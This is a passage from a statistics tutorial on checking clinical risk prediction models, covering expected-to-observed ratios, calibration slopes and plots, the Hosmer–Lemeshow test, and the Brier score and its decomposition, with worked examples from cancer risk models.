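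Later results fell on both sides of 1. *Prospective validation of the NCI Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool (Gail Model)*, a study of 40,000 Australian women, found 564 cancers where the model predicted 612, a ratio of 1.09. By the test above, that gap is about two standard deviations, at the edge of what chance would explain. A meta-analysis, *Assessment of performance of the Gail model for predicting breast cancer risk*, pooled 29 results and found a ratio of 1.16 (1.05 to 1.30). However, it attributed 98.8% of the variation between results to real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the pooled ratio is a poor guide to how the model will perform in any particular population.

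Newer models with more predictors can also get the total number of cancers wrong. *Evaluating mammographic density's contribution to improve a breast cancer risk model* (Mulder, Yang and colleagues, 2025) validated a model that adds 313 genetic variants and breast density to questionnaire answers. It used three cohorts from the United States and Sweden, with 1,468 women who developed breast cancer and 19,104 who did not. For women aged 50 or over, the pooled AUC was 0.66, but the E/O was 0.87 in both the Nurses' Health Study and the Swedish cohort, meaning the model predicted 13% fewer cancers than occurred.

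The range is even wider for lung cancer. Zhong, Sidorenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Lung Cancer Screening Selection*, applied five models to 139,120 Dutch adults, of whom 218 developed lung cancer within five years. The E/O ratios ranged from 1.02 to 7.20, so the models predicted between about 220 and 1,570 cancers. Their AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.86, so even the model that predicted about seven times as many cancers as occurred ranked people fairly well.

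### Why the ratio differs from 1

Riley and colleagues tell researchers to expect some miscalibration in an external validation, and more when the new data differ more from the development data. Several causes of miscalibration can act at once, and their effects can offset each other.

One cause is that the disease has become more or less common since the developers collected their data. The Gail model's incidence rates came from 1983 to 1987. In *Effect of changing breast cancer incidence rates on the calibration of the Gail model*, Schonfeld, Pee and colleagues (2010) tested the model on postmenopausal women in two American cohorts that began in the 1990s and found ratios of 0.87 and 0.86. When they replaced the incidence rates with those from 1995 to 2003 and kept the relative risks the same, the ratios rose to 1.03 and 1.01, so the old rates explain nearly all of the underprediction.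 The original model was well calibrated in one of the cohorts for 2003 to 2006, which suggests that incidence had by then moved back towards the older rates.

The same replacement was less successful in Singapore. *Will Absolute Risk Estimation for Time to Next Screen Work* found that using local incidence and mortality rates reduced the Gail model's overestimation, but the E/O was still 2.57 for two-year risk and 1.17 for lifetime risk. If the rates were simply too high, the ratio should be similar at both horizons. The women came from a mammography programme, and the two-year ratio may be higher because screening had already found many of the cancers that would otherwise have appeared in that period.

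A different mix of patients is a second cause, but only if the patients differ in something that the model leaves out. If the new population is older and the model includes age, $E$ rises along with $O$. Suppose that smokers have a 10% risk and non-smokers a 2% risk, and that developers fit a model without smoking in a population where 20% of people smoke. The model gives everyone a risk of 3.6%. In a population where half of the people smoke, the event rate is 6% and the E/O is 0.6. Researchers can recognise this cause if they record who smokes. The ratio would be 0.36 among smokers and 1.8 among non-smokers in both populations, because only the proportion of smokers has changed. A general rise in incidence would lower the ratio within each group.

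The study may also count different events from the ones the model predicts. Novitski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Breast cancer risk prediction with a modified BOADICEA model in Danish women*, left out in situ tumours, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, because their model doesn't predict them. These and a few other excluded tumours made up 16% of breast tumour diagnoses in Denmark in 2024. If the researchers had counted them, a perfectly calibrated model of invasive cancer would have had an E/O of about 0.84. The predictions and the diagnoses also have to cover the same length of time. The Bach model predicts lung cancer over ten years, so Zhong and colleagues rescaled its risks before comparing them with five years of diagnoses.

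Missing diagnoses have the opposite effect. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their cohort's link to the Dutch cancer registry was incomplete. If, for illustration, the link missed half of the cancers, the true ratios would run from 0.51 to 3.60. But missing cancers can't explain why the ratios differ so much between models, because all five ratios use the same 218 observed cases.

Comparing several models on the same people helps to separate differences between the models from the effects of an unusual population. In Marin County, California, where breast cancer is unusually common, researchers applied three models to 12,843 women. *Can the breast screening appointment be used to provide risk assessment* gives E/O ratios of 1.08 for the Tyrer-Cuzick model, 0.81 for Gail and 0.59 for BRCAPRO. Since $O$ is the same for all three, Gail must have predicted 25% fewer cancers than Tyrer-Cuzick.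 The county's high incidence helps to explain why a model would predict too few cancers there, but not why one model predicted so many fewer than another.

People who volunteer for research also tend to be healthier than average, which can lower $O$ and push the ratio above 1. Mulder and colleagues mention that their cohorts had healthier lifestyles than the general population, but that cannot explain why their ratios for older women were below 1. Regular screening is a more likely explanation, because it finds some cancers earlier and others that would never have caused symptoms. Researchers can check whether a cohort is unrepresentative by comparing its incidence with national figures at the same ages. Novitski and colleagues did so for Danish blood donors, who have to be healthy to donate, and found slightly more breast cancer among them than among Danish women in general.

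Finally, a model can appear to overestimate risk because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose it correctly predicts that 1,000 people each have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and their doctors respond by prescribing a drug that cuts the risk by a quarter. Then 150 people have a heart attack instead of 200, and the E/O is 1.33. If treatment is the cause, the overestimation should be concentrated among people whose risk was high enough to be treated.

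However, that pattern does not prove that preventive treatment caused the overestimation. In the Australian study, the Gail model's ratio was 1.65 for the tenth of women with the highest predicted risks, which preventive treatment could explain. But Costantino and colleagues also found overestimation at the top of the range, in women who were taking a placebo. Records of who started treatment, and when, are better evidence.

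### Two simple repairs

The simplest way to correct the average is to multiply every predicted risk by O/E. A second way is to add the calibration intercept to everyone's log-odds. For the ten people, the first repair multiplies each risk by 2/2.5, or 0.8, and the second subtracts 0.37 from each person's log-odds:

| Person | Original risk | Multiplied by 0.8 | Log-odds shifted by −0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
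| 1 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Sum for all ten | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both repairs bring the ratio to 1 and leave the AUC at 0.8125. Scaling reduces every risk by the same percentage, while the log-odds shift reduces high risks by a smaller percentage than low ones.

Scaling can produce impossible risks above 1 when a model has underestimated risk. If five of the ten people had had the event, O/E would be 2, and scaling would raise person 10's risk from 0.70 to 1.40. With ADNEX, multiplying by 1.23 would give a risk above 1 to every woman whose original risk was above 0.81. Shifting the log-odds avoids this problem because any log-odds value converts back to a number between 0 and 1. In the ten-person example, the shift would be 1.50 and would raise person 10's risk to 0.91.

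The choice can also affect treatment. A woman with an ADNEX risk of 5% would have a risk of 6% after scaling but 11% after the log-odds shift. Only the second is over the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. For a rare disease in which nobody's risk is high, the two repairs give nearly the same risks.

Either repair forces the ratio to be 1 in the data used to make it, so a ratio of 1 there is no evidence that the repair worked. Testing the repaired model requires data from new people. With only two events, as in the ten-person example, the correction would mostly fit noise. The update by Schonfeld and colleagues is more convincing, because the new incidence rates came from national cancer registries and nothing forced the ratios in their two cohorts to be near 1.

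Whether to recalibrate a model depends on the cause of the miscalibration. A change in incidence rates is a good reason to recalibrate. But if the study missed half of the cancers, recalibrating would halve risks that had been correct. If treatment lowered the event rate, the recalibrated model would predict lower risks for the people who benefited from treatment, and doctors might then stop offering treatment to similar patients.

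### Why no cut-off fits every model

Feng and colleagues call E/O ratios between 0.55 and 0.79 "great". If their E/O means expected over observed, a model with a ratio of 0.55 predicted only 55 cancers for every 100 that occurred. A fixed rule, such as accepting any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, would ignore the size of the study, even though chance moves the ratio more when fewer events are expected. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 25 events, chance alone will put the ratio outside that range nearly a quarter of the time. With 400 expected events, this would almost never happen.

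Even a precisely known ratio can be harmless in one setting and serious in another. The Gail model's 0.87 falls inside the range, but American guidance recommended considering the preventive drugs tamoxifen or raloxifene at a five-year risk of 1.66%. If the model underestimated everyone's risk by the same percentage, it would predict about 1.44% for a woman whose true risk was 1.66%, putting her below the threshold. Schonfeld and colleagues found that updating the model's incidence rates moved 13% to 14% of women aged 50 to 55 from below the threshold to at or above it.

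ADNEX had a worse ratio, 0.81, but still seemed useful. Van Calster and colleagues calculated its net benefit, which weighs cancers found against unnecessary advanced surgery. At every risk threshold from 5% to 40%, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to all the women or to none.

The effect of miscalibration also depends on how a programme selects people. If a lung screening programme has 5,000 places and offers them to the people at highest predicted risk, multiplying everyone's predicted risk by seven doesn't change who is offered a scan. The British programme instead invites people whose predicted risk reaches a fixed level, which for one of its two models is 1.51% over six years. If that model predicted twice everyone's real risk, the programme would invite people whose real risk was as low as about 0.76%.

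## What miscalibration can a ratio of 1 conceal?

In this invented example, a model gives 800 people a risk of 5% and another 200 people a risk of 30%:

| Predicted risk | People | Expected events | Observed events | Event rate | E/O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 72 | 9% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 28 | 14% | 2.14 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 1.00 |

The E/O ratio is exactly 1, but both predicted risks are wrong. The model predicted 32 too few events in the first group and 32 too many in the second, and these errors cancel in the totals. Multiplying every risk by O/E or adding the calibration intercept would change nothing, because O/E is 1 and the intercept is 0.

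Errors like these can harm patients. A doctor who would accept up to four unnecessary treatments to help one person who would have the event should treat people with a risk of at least 20%. Using this model, the doctor would treat all 200 people in the second group, but only 28 of them have the event. The other 172 treatments do as much harm as 43 necessary ones do good, so treating nobody would have been better. A doctor with a threshold of 7% would leave the first group untreated, although 9% of them have the event.

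### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | E/O ratio or calibration intercept |
| Weak | Also, predicted risks are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate | Calibration intercept and slope |
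| Moderate | Among people with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk | Calibration plot |
| Strong | The event rate equals the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values | Only partly testable, by comparing subgroups |

The model in the example reaches the first level but not the second. People usually mean moderate calibration when they say "calibration", but moderate calibration doesn't make a model informative. A model that gave all 1,000 people a risk of 10% would be moderately calibrated.

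Moderate calibration protects against harmful decisions, but weak calibration may not. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove that, if the treatment threshold reflects the harms of the two kinds of error, using a moderately calibrated model is on average at least as good as treating everyone or treating nobody. This is because people with predicted risks above the threshold have event rates above it, and people with predicted risks below it have event rates below it.

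Strong calibration would be better still, but it is unachievable in practice. The same researchers simulated an outcome that depended on four predictors with three possible values each, giving 81 combinations. They fitted a model of the correct form to 10,000 people and tested it on 10,000 others, but the event rates for individual combinations did not match the predicted risks. The match was nearly perfect only when both samples had 10 million people.

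Real developers also don't know the correct form of the model, including which predictors interact or have curved effects, and they measure predictors with error. They can't check whether each predicted risk is correct, because a continuous predictor such as blood pressure can give every patient a unique combination of values, leaving only one outcome to compare with each prediction.

### The calibration slope

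To find the calibration slope, researchers fit a logistic model to the validation sample with the predicted log-odds as its only predictor:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_i=1)}{1-P(y_i=1)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If the slope $b$ is below 1, the predicted risks are too extreme, so high risks tend to be too high and low risks too low. If it is above 1, the predicted risks are too close together. In the 1,000-person example, the two predicted risks differ by 2.10 in log-odds but the two event rates differ by only 0.50, so the slope is 0.50/2.10, or 0.24.

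Slopes below 1 are common because a model fitted to a small sample picks up chance patterns and exaggerates the differences in risk between people. When Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues fitted a model of the correct form to 100 simulated people, its slope in 10,000 new people was 0.80. A small validation sample can also make a good model look overfitted. A model they fitted to 10,000 people had a slope of 1.00 in 10,000 new people, but 0.75 in a sample of 100.

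The slope and the E/O ratio detect different errors. ADNEX predicted too few ovarian cancers, but Van Calster and colleagues found a slope of 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predicted risks was about right.

A model can also pass both checks and still be miscalibrated, because the slope describes only a straight-line relationship on the log-odds scale. In another simulation in the 2016 paper, risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the model used its raw value. In the development data the intercept was 0 and the slope 1, as they always are for a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, but a more flexible curve showed that the predicted risks were wrong.

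### Calibration plots

A calibration plot shows the event rate (vertical axis) at each predicted risk (horizontal axis). For a perfectly calibrated model, the curve is the diagonal line. The curve is above the diagonal where the model underestimates risk and below it where the model overestimates risk. The manual for CalibrationCurves, a software package that draws these plots, shows the typical curve of an overfitted model, which is above the diagonal at low predicted risks and below it at high ones. The 1,000-person example has the same pattern, with points at (5%, 9%) and (30%, 14%).

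In real data, few people have the same predicted risk, so analysts have to estimate the event rate at a particular risk from people with similar risks. One common method is loess, which fits a small regression around each predicted risk and gives more weight to people whose risks are closer to it. The analyst chooses the "span", which sets how many people each regression includes. A wide span can smooth away real errors, and a narrow one makes the curve follow chance variation.

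Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, tested loess calibration curves on simulated data and found that the software's default span of 0.75 worked well. The curves revealed moderately nonlinear effects and moderately strong interactions that a model had left out. Problems were easier to see in larger samples and when the event was more common.

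In small samples, a calibration curve can be badly wrong. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Each validation had 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients with predicted risks below 5%, the curves' estimated event rates ranged from about 0 to 30%. A calibration plot therefore needs a confidence band around the curve.

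### Ratios by tenth of risk and by subgroup

A simpler check is to sort people by predicted risk, divide them into ten equal groups, and calculate the E/O ratio in each. This shows the direction and size of errors without a smoother. For example, it showed that the Gail model greatly overestimated risk in the tenth of Australian women with the highest predicted risk.

However, errors can cancel within a tenth just as they do in a whole sample. If a tenth contains 100 people, half with a predicted risk of 20% and half with 60%, the expected numbers of events are 10 and 30. If 15 and 25 occur, the tenth's ratio is 1 although the first predicted risk is too low and the second too high. The top tenth is especially prone to this because it often covers a wide range of risks.

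Small counts also make the ratios unreliable. With 10 expected events in a group, chance alone can easily move a perfectly calibrated model's ratio anywhere between 0.63 and 2.5. With only two expected events, there is about a 13% chance that none will occur, in which case the ratio cannot be calculated. Even if each group's ratio has only a 5% chance of falling outside its expected range, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will.

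Researchers can also calculate the ratio in subgroups, such as by sex or age, which can reveal errors that a calibration plot misses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 men and 1,000 women a risk of 20%, and 250 of the men and 150 of the women have the event. The overall event rate is 20%, so the point on the plot is on the diagonal. But the E/O is 0.80 for men and 1.33 for women. Combining characteristics, such as sex, age and smoking, tests the model more strictly but soon leaves too few events in each subgroup.

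### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test turns a grouped comparison into a single p-value. It usually divides people into tenths of predicted risk and calculates

$$H=\sum_g\frac{(O_g-E_g)^2}{n_g\,\bar p_g\,(1-\bar p_g)}$$

where $O_g$ and $E_g$ are the observed and expected events in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of people in it, and $\bar p_g$ is their average predicted risk. The p-value, which comes from a chi-squared distribution, is the probability of a value of $H$ at least this large if the predicted risks are correct.

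For the two groups in the 1,000-person example, $H$ is 1,024/38 + 1,024/42, or 51.3, and the p-value is far below 0.001. If the groups had 8 and 92 events instead of 72 and 28, $H$ would still be 51.3, because squaring the differences removes their direction. But the model would have overestimated risk in the first group and underestimated it in the second, the opposite of the original errors, and the slope would be 2.1 instead of 0.24.

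The p-value doesn't show the size of the errors either, because it also depends on the sample size. If the example had only 100 people, with 7 events among 80 and 3 among 20, the event rates would be almost the same as before, but the p-value would be 0.10. But if a model predicted a 10% risk for each of a million people and 10.1% of them had the event, the p-value would be below 0.001 even though the error hardly matters.

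Researchers still cite large p-values as evidence of good calibration. *Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure* does so with p-values of 0.68 and 0.52. It also reports an intercept of 0.000 and a slope of 1.000 in both its development and validation cohorts. Logistic regression guarantees those values in the data used to fit the model, but a fixed model would be very unlikely to produce both in new patients. The researchers may have refitted the model to the validation cohort before testing it.

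### Summarising a calibration plot in one number

The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the smoothed curve and the diagonal, taken over everyone in the sample:

$$\mathrm{ICI}=\frac1n\sum_i\left|\hat g(p_i)-p_i\right|$$

Here $\hat g(p_i)$ is the event rate that the curve gives for predicted risk $p_i$. The expected calibration error (ECE), popular in machine learning, uses groups instead of a curve. For the 1,000 people, the average error is (800 × 0.04 + 200 × 0.16)/1,000, or 0.064. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* defines two related indices, E50 and E90, as the median and the 90th percentile of the same distances.

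Errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap between the average predicted risk and the event rate but not in the ICI, so comparing the two shows whether a model's errors are mostly in the same direction. ADNEX had an ICI of 0.094, and its average predicted risk was about 0.090 below the event rate, so nearly all of its errors were in the same direction. In the 1,000-person example, the gap is zero and all of the error comes from risks that are too extreme.

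In *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics for quantifying the calibration*, Austin and Steyerberg (2019) found that these metrics distinguished between models more clearly than visual comparison of their calibration curves did. But the ICI depends on the choice of smoother, the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are grouped, and neither shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk.

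Both summaries also tend to be too high. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance moves the estimated curve off the diagonal, and every departure counts as an error. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) show in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* that where the true error is zero, the expected absolute error is about 0.8 times the curve's standard error. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore appear to have an average error of 0.04 in a small subgroup with a standard error of 0.05, but 0.008 in a large one with a standard error of 0.01. It could seem unfair to a minority group only because the study included few of its members. The paper gives corrections that remove much of this bias.

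### Adding up errors in order of risk

Sadatsafavi and Petkau describe a method that needs neither groups nor a smoother. List people from the lowest predicted risk to the highest and keep a running total of outcomes minus predicted risks:

$$C_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}(y_j-p_j)$$

The total tends to rise where the model underestimates risk and fall where it overestimates. In the 1,000-person example, it is 72 − 40 = 32 after the first group and returns to 0 after the second. The final value is always $O-E$, so an E/O of 1 means only that the total ends at zero, however far from zero it was earlier. Dividing the largest distance from zero by the number of people gives a measure of miscalibration, here about 0.032.

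The researchers' "bridge test" combines two p-values, one from their $z$ test of the gap between $E$ and $O$ and one from a test of whether the path deviates too far from a straight line between its start and end. They applied it to a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, fitted to only 500 patients and tested on 23,034. The model's E/O was within 2% of 1 (p = 0.487), but the path deviated too far from the line (p < 0.001). On average, the model underestimated risk by 0.75 percentage points for patients with predicted risks below 23% and overestimated it by 3.5 points for the rest.

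Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the bridge test can give a tiny p-value for a trivial error in a very large sample. But a graph of the running total shows where the errors occur and their direction.

### Is the ratio still worth reporting?

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot and rate the ratio "not essential", because it assesses calibration only partially. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the plot among four essential items to report. A plot does show far more than the ratio, and a ratio of 1 should never be the only evidence that a model is well calibrated.

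Still, the ratio has advantages over a calibration curve. It involves no choice of smoother, span or groups, so two analysts with the same data will get the same answer. It also gives the error in the total number of events, which a screening programme needs to plan staff and scans. That error is hard to judge from a curve, because a stretch representing 800 people can look no more important than one representing 200.

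Estimating the ratio also takes fewer events than estimating the calibration slope. For the covid-19 model, Riley and colleagues calculated that a validation study would need 182 events to estimate the ratio with a 95% interval 0.22 wide, but 408 to estimate the slope with an interval 0.30 wide. Even with 408 events, simulated calibration curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points for most predicted risks. With 100 events, they differed by 20 to 25 points.

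However, the ratio is also imprecise in small studies. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated validations of a model for diagnosing blood clots and judged that 100 events gave imprecise estimates of both mean calibration and the calibration slope. The confidence interval for the slope was on average 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200.

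Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend at least 200 people with the event and 200 without it for a flexible calibration curve, and at least 100 of each for the calibration intercept and slope. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for each model, but these figures are a reasonable starting point. A study large enough for a curve should also report the ratio. In a smaller study, the ratio may be the only calibration result worth interpreting, and it can still be enough to detect a large error. If a model predicts 60 cancers and 20 occur, the ratio is 3, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.7. Twenty cancers are far too few for a calibration curve, but enough to show that the predicted risks are much too high on average.

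## What does the mean squared error add?

The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, and the E/O ratio compares only their sum with the number of events. The Brier score compares each person's predicted risk with that person's own outcome. It is the mean of the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The mean squared error ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier (1950) proposed a score of this kind for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts.

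In the ten-person example, person 1 had a predicted risk of 0.02 and no event, which adds 0.0004 to the sum of squared errors. Person 6 had a predicted risk of 0.20 and did have the event, which adds 0.64, about half of the total of 1.27. Dividing the total by ten gives a mean squared error of 0.127. The table compares these predictions with three other sets for the same people.

| Predictions | AUC | E/O | Brier score |
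|---|---|---|---|
| Original risks | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.127 |
| Original risks halved | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.137 |
| 20% for everyone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.160 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.250 |

Halving the risks makes the Brier score worse but leaves the AUC unchanged. Giving everyone a risk of 20% makes the score worse still, even though the E/O ratio is then perfect. The Brier score therefore responds to both poor calibration and poor discrimination. With only ten people, however, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

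### The scaled Brier score

If the event rate is $\bar y$, predicting a risk of $\bar y$ for everyone gives a mean squared error of $\bar y(1-\bar y)$. This is 0.25 when half of the people have the event, 0.09 when 10% do and 0.0099 when 1% do. A mean squared error of 0.10 would be good in the first case but worse than this constant prediction in the other two.

Researchers sometimes overlook how the mean squared error depends on how common the outcome is. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders*, which tested a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, describes 0.25 as the score for random chance. If 10% of people reoffended, a tool with a score of 0.15 would look better than chance by that standard, but giving everyone a risk of 10% would produce a lower error of 0.09.

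The scaled Brier score, also called the index of prediction accuracy, measures the improvement over the constant prediction:

$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{scaled}}=1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

For the ten people it is 1 − 0.127/0.160, or 0.205. A value of 0 means the model did no better than the constant prediction, and a negative value means it did worse.

Steyerberg and colleagues use the average predicted risk in the denominator instead of the event rate. The two are equal in the data used to fit a logistic regression, but they can differ in a validation sample. For the ten people, the average predicted risk is 25%, so their version gives 0.32 instead of 0.205. The score is higher only because the model overestimates risk, so the event rate is the safer choice.

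### Why the true risk has the best expected score

Let $q$ be a person's true risk, meaning the long-run event rate among people with the same predictor values. If a model predicts $p$, the squared error is $(1-p)^2$ when the event happens and $p^2$ when it doesn't, so the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=p^2-2pq+q=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't depend on the prediction, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p=q$, so the expected score is lowest only at the true risk. Statisticians call such a measure strictly proper. The AUC is proper but not strictly proper, because wrong risks can give the same AUC as the true ones.

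The errors need to be squared. If we used the absolute difference between prediction and outcome instead, the expected error would be $q+p(1-2q)$, which is lowest at $p=0$ for anyone with a true risk below 50%. The original predictions for the ten people have a mean absolute error of 0.27, but giving everyone a risk of zero would reduce it to 0.20.

Improper measures can mislead in real studies too. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to their validation sample, every strictly proper measure improved, but classification accuracy at the 10% threshold, which is improper, got worse.

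### The part of the score that better predictions cannot remove

Averaging the result over everyone in a sample gives

$$E(\mathrm{BS})=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2}_{\text{distance from the true risks}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}_{\text{irreducible part}}$$

The irreducible part remains even if every predicted risk is exactly right. Only adding informative predictors can reduce it, because doing so changes the true risks.

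The part of the mean squared error due to the randomness of outcomes is often much larger than the part due to wrong predictions. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a prediction 0.1 away from the true risk adds only 0.01 to the expected score. But if the true risk is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the expected score rises by 0.07 even when the prediction is perfect. In simulations based on health survey data, perfect predictions of one outcome had a median score of 0.168. Predictions of another outcome that were all 10 percentage points too high had a lower, and so apparently better, median score of 0.064, which means that someone comparing the two scores would choose the wrong model.

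The scaled Brier score doesn't solve this problem. If every predicted risk equals the true risk, the scaled score in a large sample is the variance of the true risks divided by $\bar q(1-\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is their average. The earlier model, which correctly gave half of its population a risk of 2% and the other half 18%, had an AUC of 0.72 but a scaled score of only 0.071. If the risks were 0.2% and 1.8%, the AUC would be 0.70 and the scaled score 0.0065. For a rare event, a model can therefore have perfect predictions and useful discrimination but a scaled score near zero.

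Comparing two models on the same people avoids the difficulty because the irreducible part of the Brier score is the same for both. The expected difference between their scores therefore equals the difference between their mean squared distances from the true risks, even though the true risks are unknown.

### Another measure with the same name

In simulation studies, "mean squared error" often means only the mean squared difference between the predicted risks and the true risks, which the researchers know because they used them to generate the data. Martin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Prediction Models to Predict the Risk of Multiple Binary Outcomes*, compared methods for predicting two conditions at once and calculated this error for each model in 10,000 simulated people. A model that predicted every true risk exactly would have an error of zero, but its Brier score would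 usually be above zero.

The two numbers can be very different. In the 1,000-person example from the previous section, the event rate was 9% among the 800 people with a predicted risk of 5% and 14% among the 200 with a predicted risk of 30%. If those rates were the true risks, the mean squared error between predicted and true risks would be 0.0064, while the Brier score, which compares predictions with outcomes, is 0.0960. Readers of a paper that reports a mean squared error should check whether the researchers compared the predictions with risks or with outcomes.

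### Murphy's decomposition

Real data don't include true risks, but they do include event rates for groups of people. The meteorologist Allan Murphy used these to split the score into three parts, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Put everyone with the same predicted risk into one group. If group $k$ has $n_k$ people, a predicted risk of $p_k$ and an event rate of $\bar y_k$, then

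$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' event rates are from the overall rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the score of the constant prediction. For the 1,000 people:

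| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² | 0.0064 |
| Resolution | 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.04² | 0.0004 |
| Uncertainty | 0.10 × 0.90 | 0.0900 |
| Brier score | 0.0064 − 0.0004 + 0.0900 | 0.0960 |

Giving everyone a risk of 10% would have given a mean squared error of 0.0900, which is lower than the model's, so the model is worse than having no model at all. Its scaled Brier score is −0.067. Neither of the other measures shows this, because the E/O ratio is exactly 1 and the AUC is about 0.54, slightly better than chance.

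Recalibrating the model by replacing its predicted risks with 9% and 14% would remove the 0.0064 due to miscalibration and lower the mean squared error to 0.0896, barely better than the constant prediction. Recalibration cannot fix the main remaining problem, which is that the model hardly separates higher-risk from lower-risk people.

When predicted risks are continuous, analysts usually group people with similar risks, often into tenths. The three parts then don't add up exactly to the score, but Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, consider the difference small enough to ignore in most applications.

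Small groups are a bigger problem. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the decomposition of a sample's score overstates how much recalibration could improve it. The ten-person example is an extreme case. Everyone has a different predicted risk, so each person forms a group with an event rate of 0 or 1. Reliability is 0.127, and both resolution and uncertainty are 0.160. Taken literally, these values mean that recalibration could reduce the score to zero, but only by giving each person their own outcome as a prediction.

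### Misreadings of a low score

A low Brier score is not evidence of good calibration. Suppose 2% of people have an event and a model gives everyone a risk of 4%. The model predicts twice as many events as occur, but its score is 0.0200, almost the same as the 0.0196 for giving everyone the correct 2%. A perfectly calibrated model can score much worse: if everyone's true risk is 50% and the model predicts exactly that, its score is 0.25.

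Even so, Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, counted the Brier score and its square root as measures of calibration. Eight of the 38 studies they reviewed reported calibration, and one of those eight reported a Brier score. By itself, a Brier score does not show whether a model's predicted risks were too high or too low. According to the review, fewer than 10% of people with the mental disorders it discusses are violent, so even an uninformative model for them could have a low score.

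It is possible to derive a test of calibration from the score. If the predicted risks are correct, the expected Brier score is the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Spiegelhalter's test, which Zhu and colleagues describe, divides the gap between the actual and expected scores by its standard error:

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i(y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

For the 1,000 people, the actual score is 0.096, the expected score is 0.080 and $Z$ is 2.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For the ten people, $Z$ is −0.3, which gives no evidence of miscalibration. However, errors in different groups can cancel in this test, as they can in the E/O ratio, and errors at a predicted risk of 50% get no weight because the factor $1-2p_i$ is zero there.

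Even a perfect model, which predicts everyone's true risk exactly, has a mean squared error above zero if those risks lie between 0 and 1. The error is zero only when every prediction is 0 or 1 and all of them are correct. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.167 when true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A score of zero in real data is a reason to look for a mistake, such as a predictor that was recorded after the outcome and reveals it.

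A model that scores close to the constant prediction isn't necessarily useless either. The true risks may differ little between people, or the sample may be small. In simulations in Hoessly's published version (2026), even perfect predictions for 300 people sometimes scored worse than the constant prediction.

### Does the score measure clinical usefulness?

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that nobody should use the score to decide whether a test or model belongs in the clinic. One of their examples is surgery for a cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes unnecessarily does relatively little harm. They compare two tests that give only a positive or negative result, which they treat as a predicted risk of 1 or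 0. Per 1,000 patients, the results are:

| Test | Missed cases | False alarms | Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 95% | 100 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
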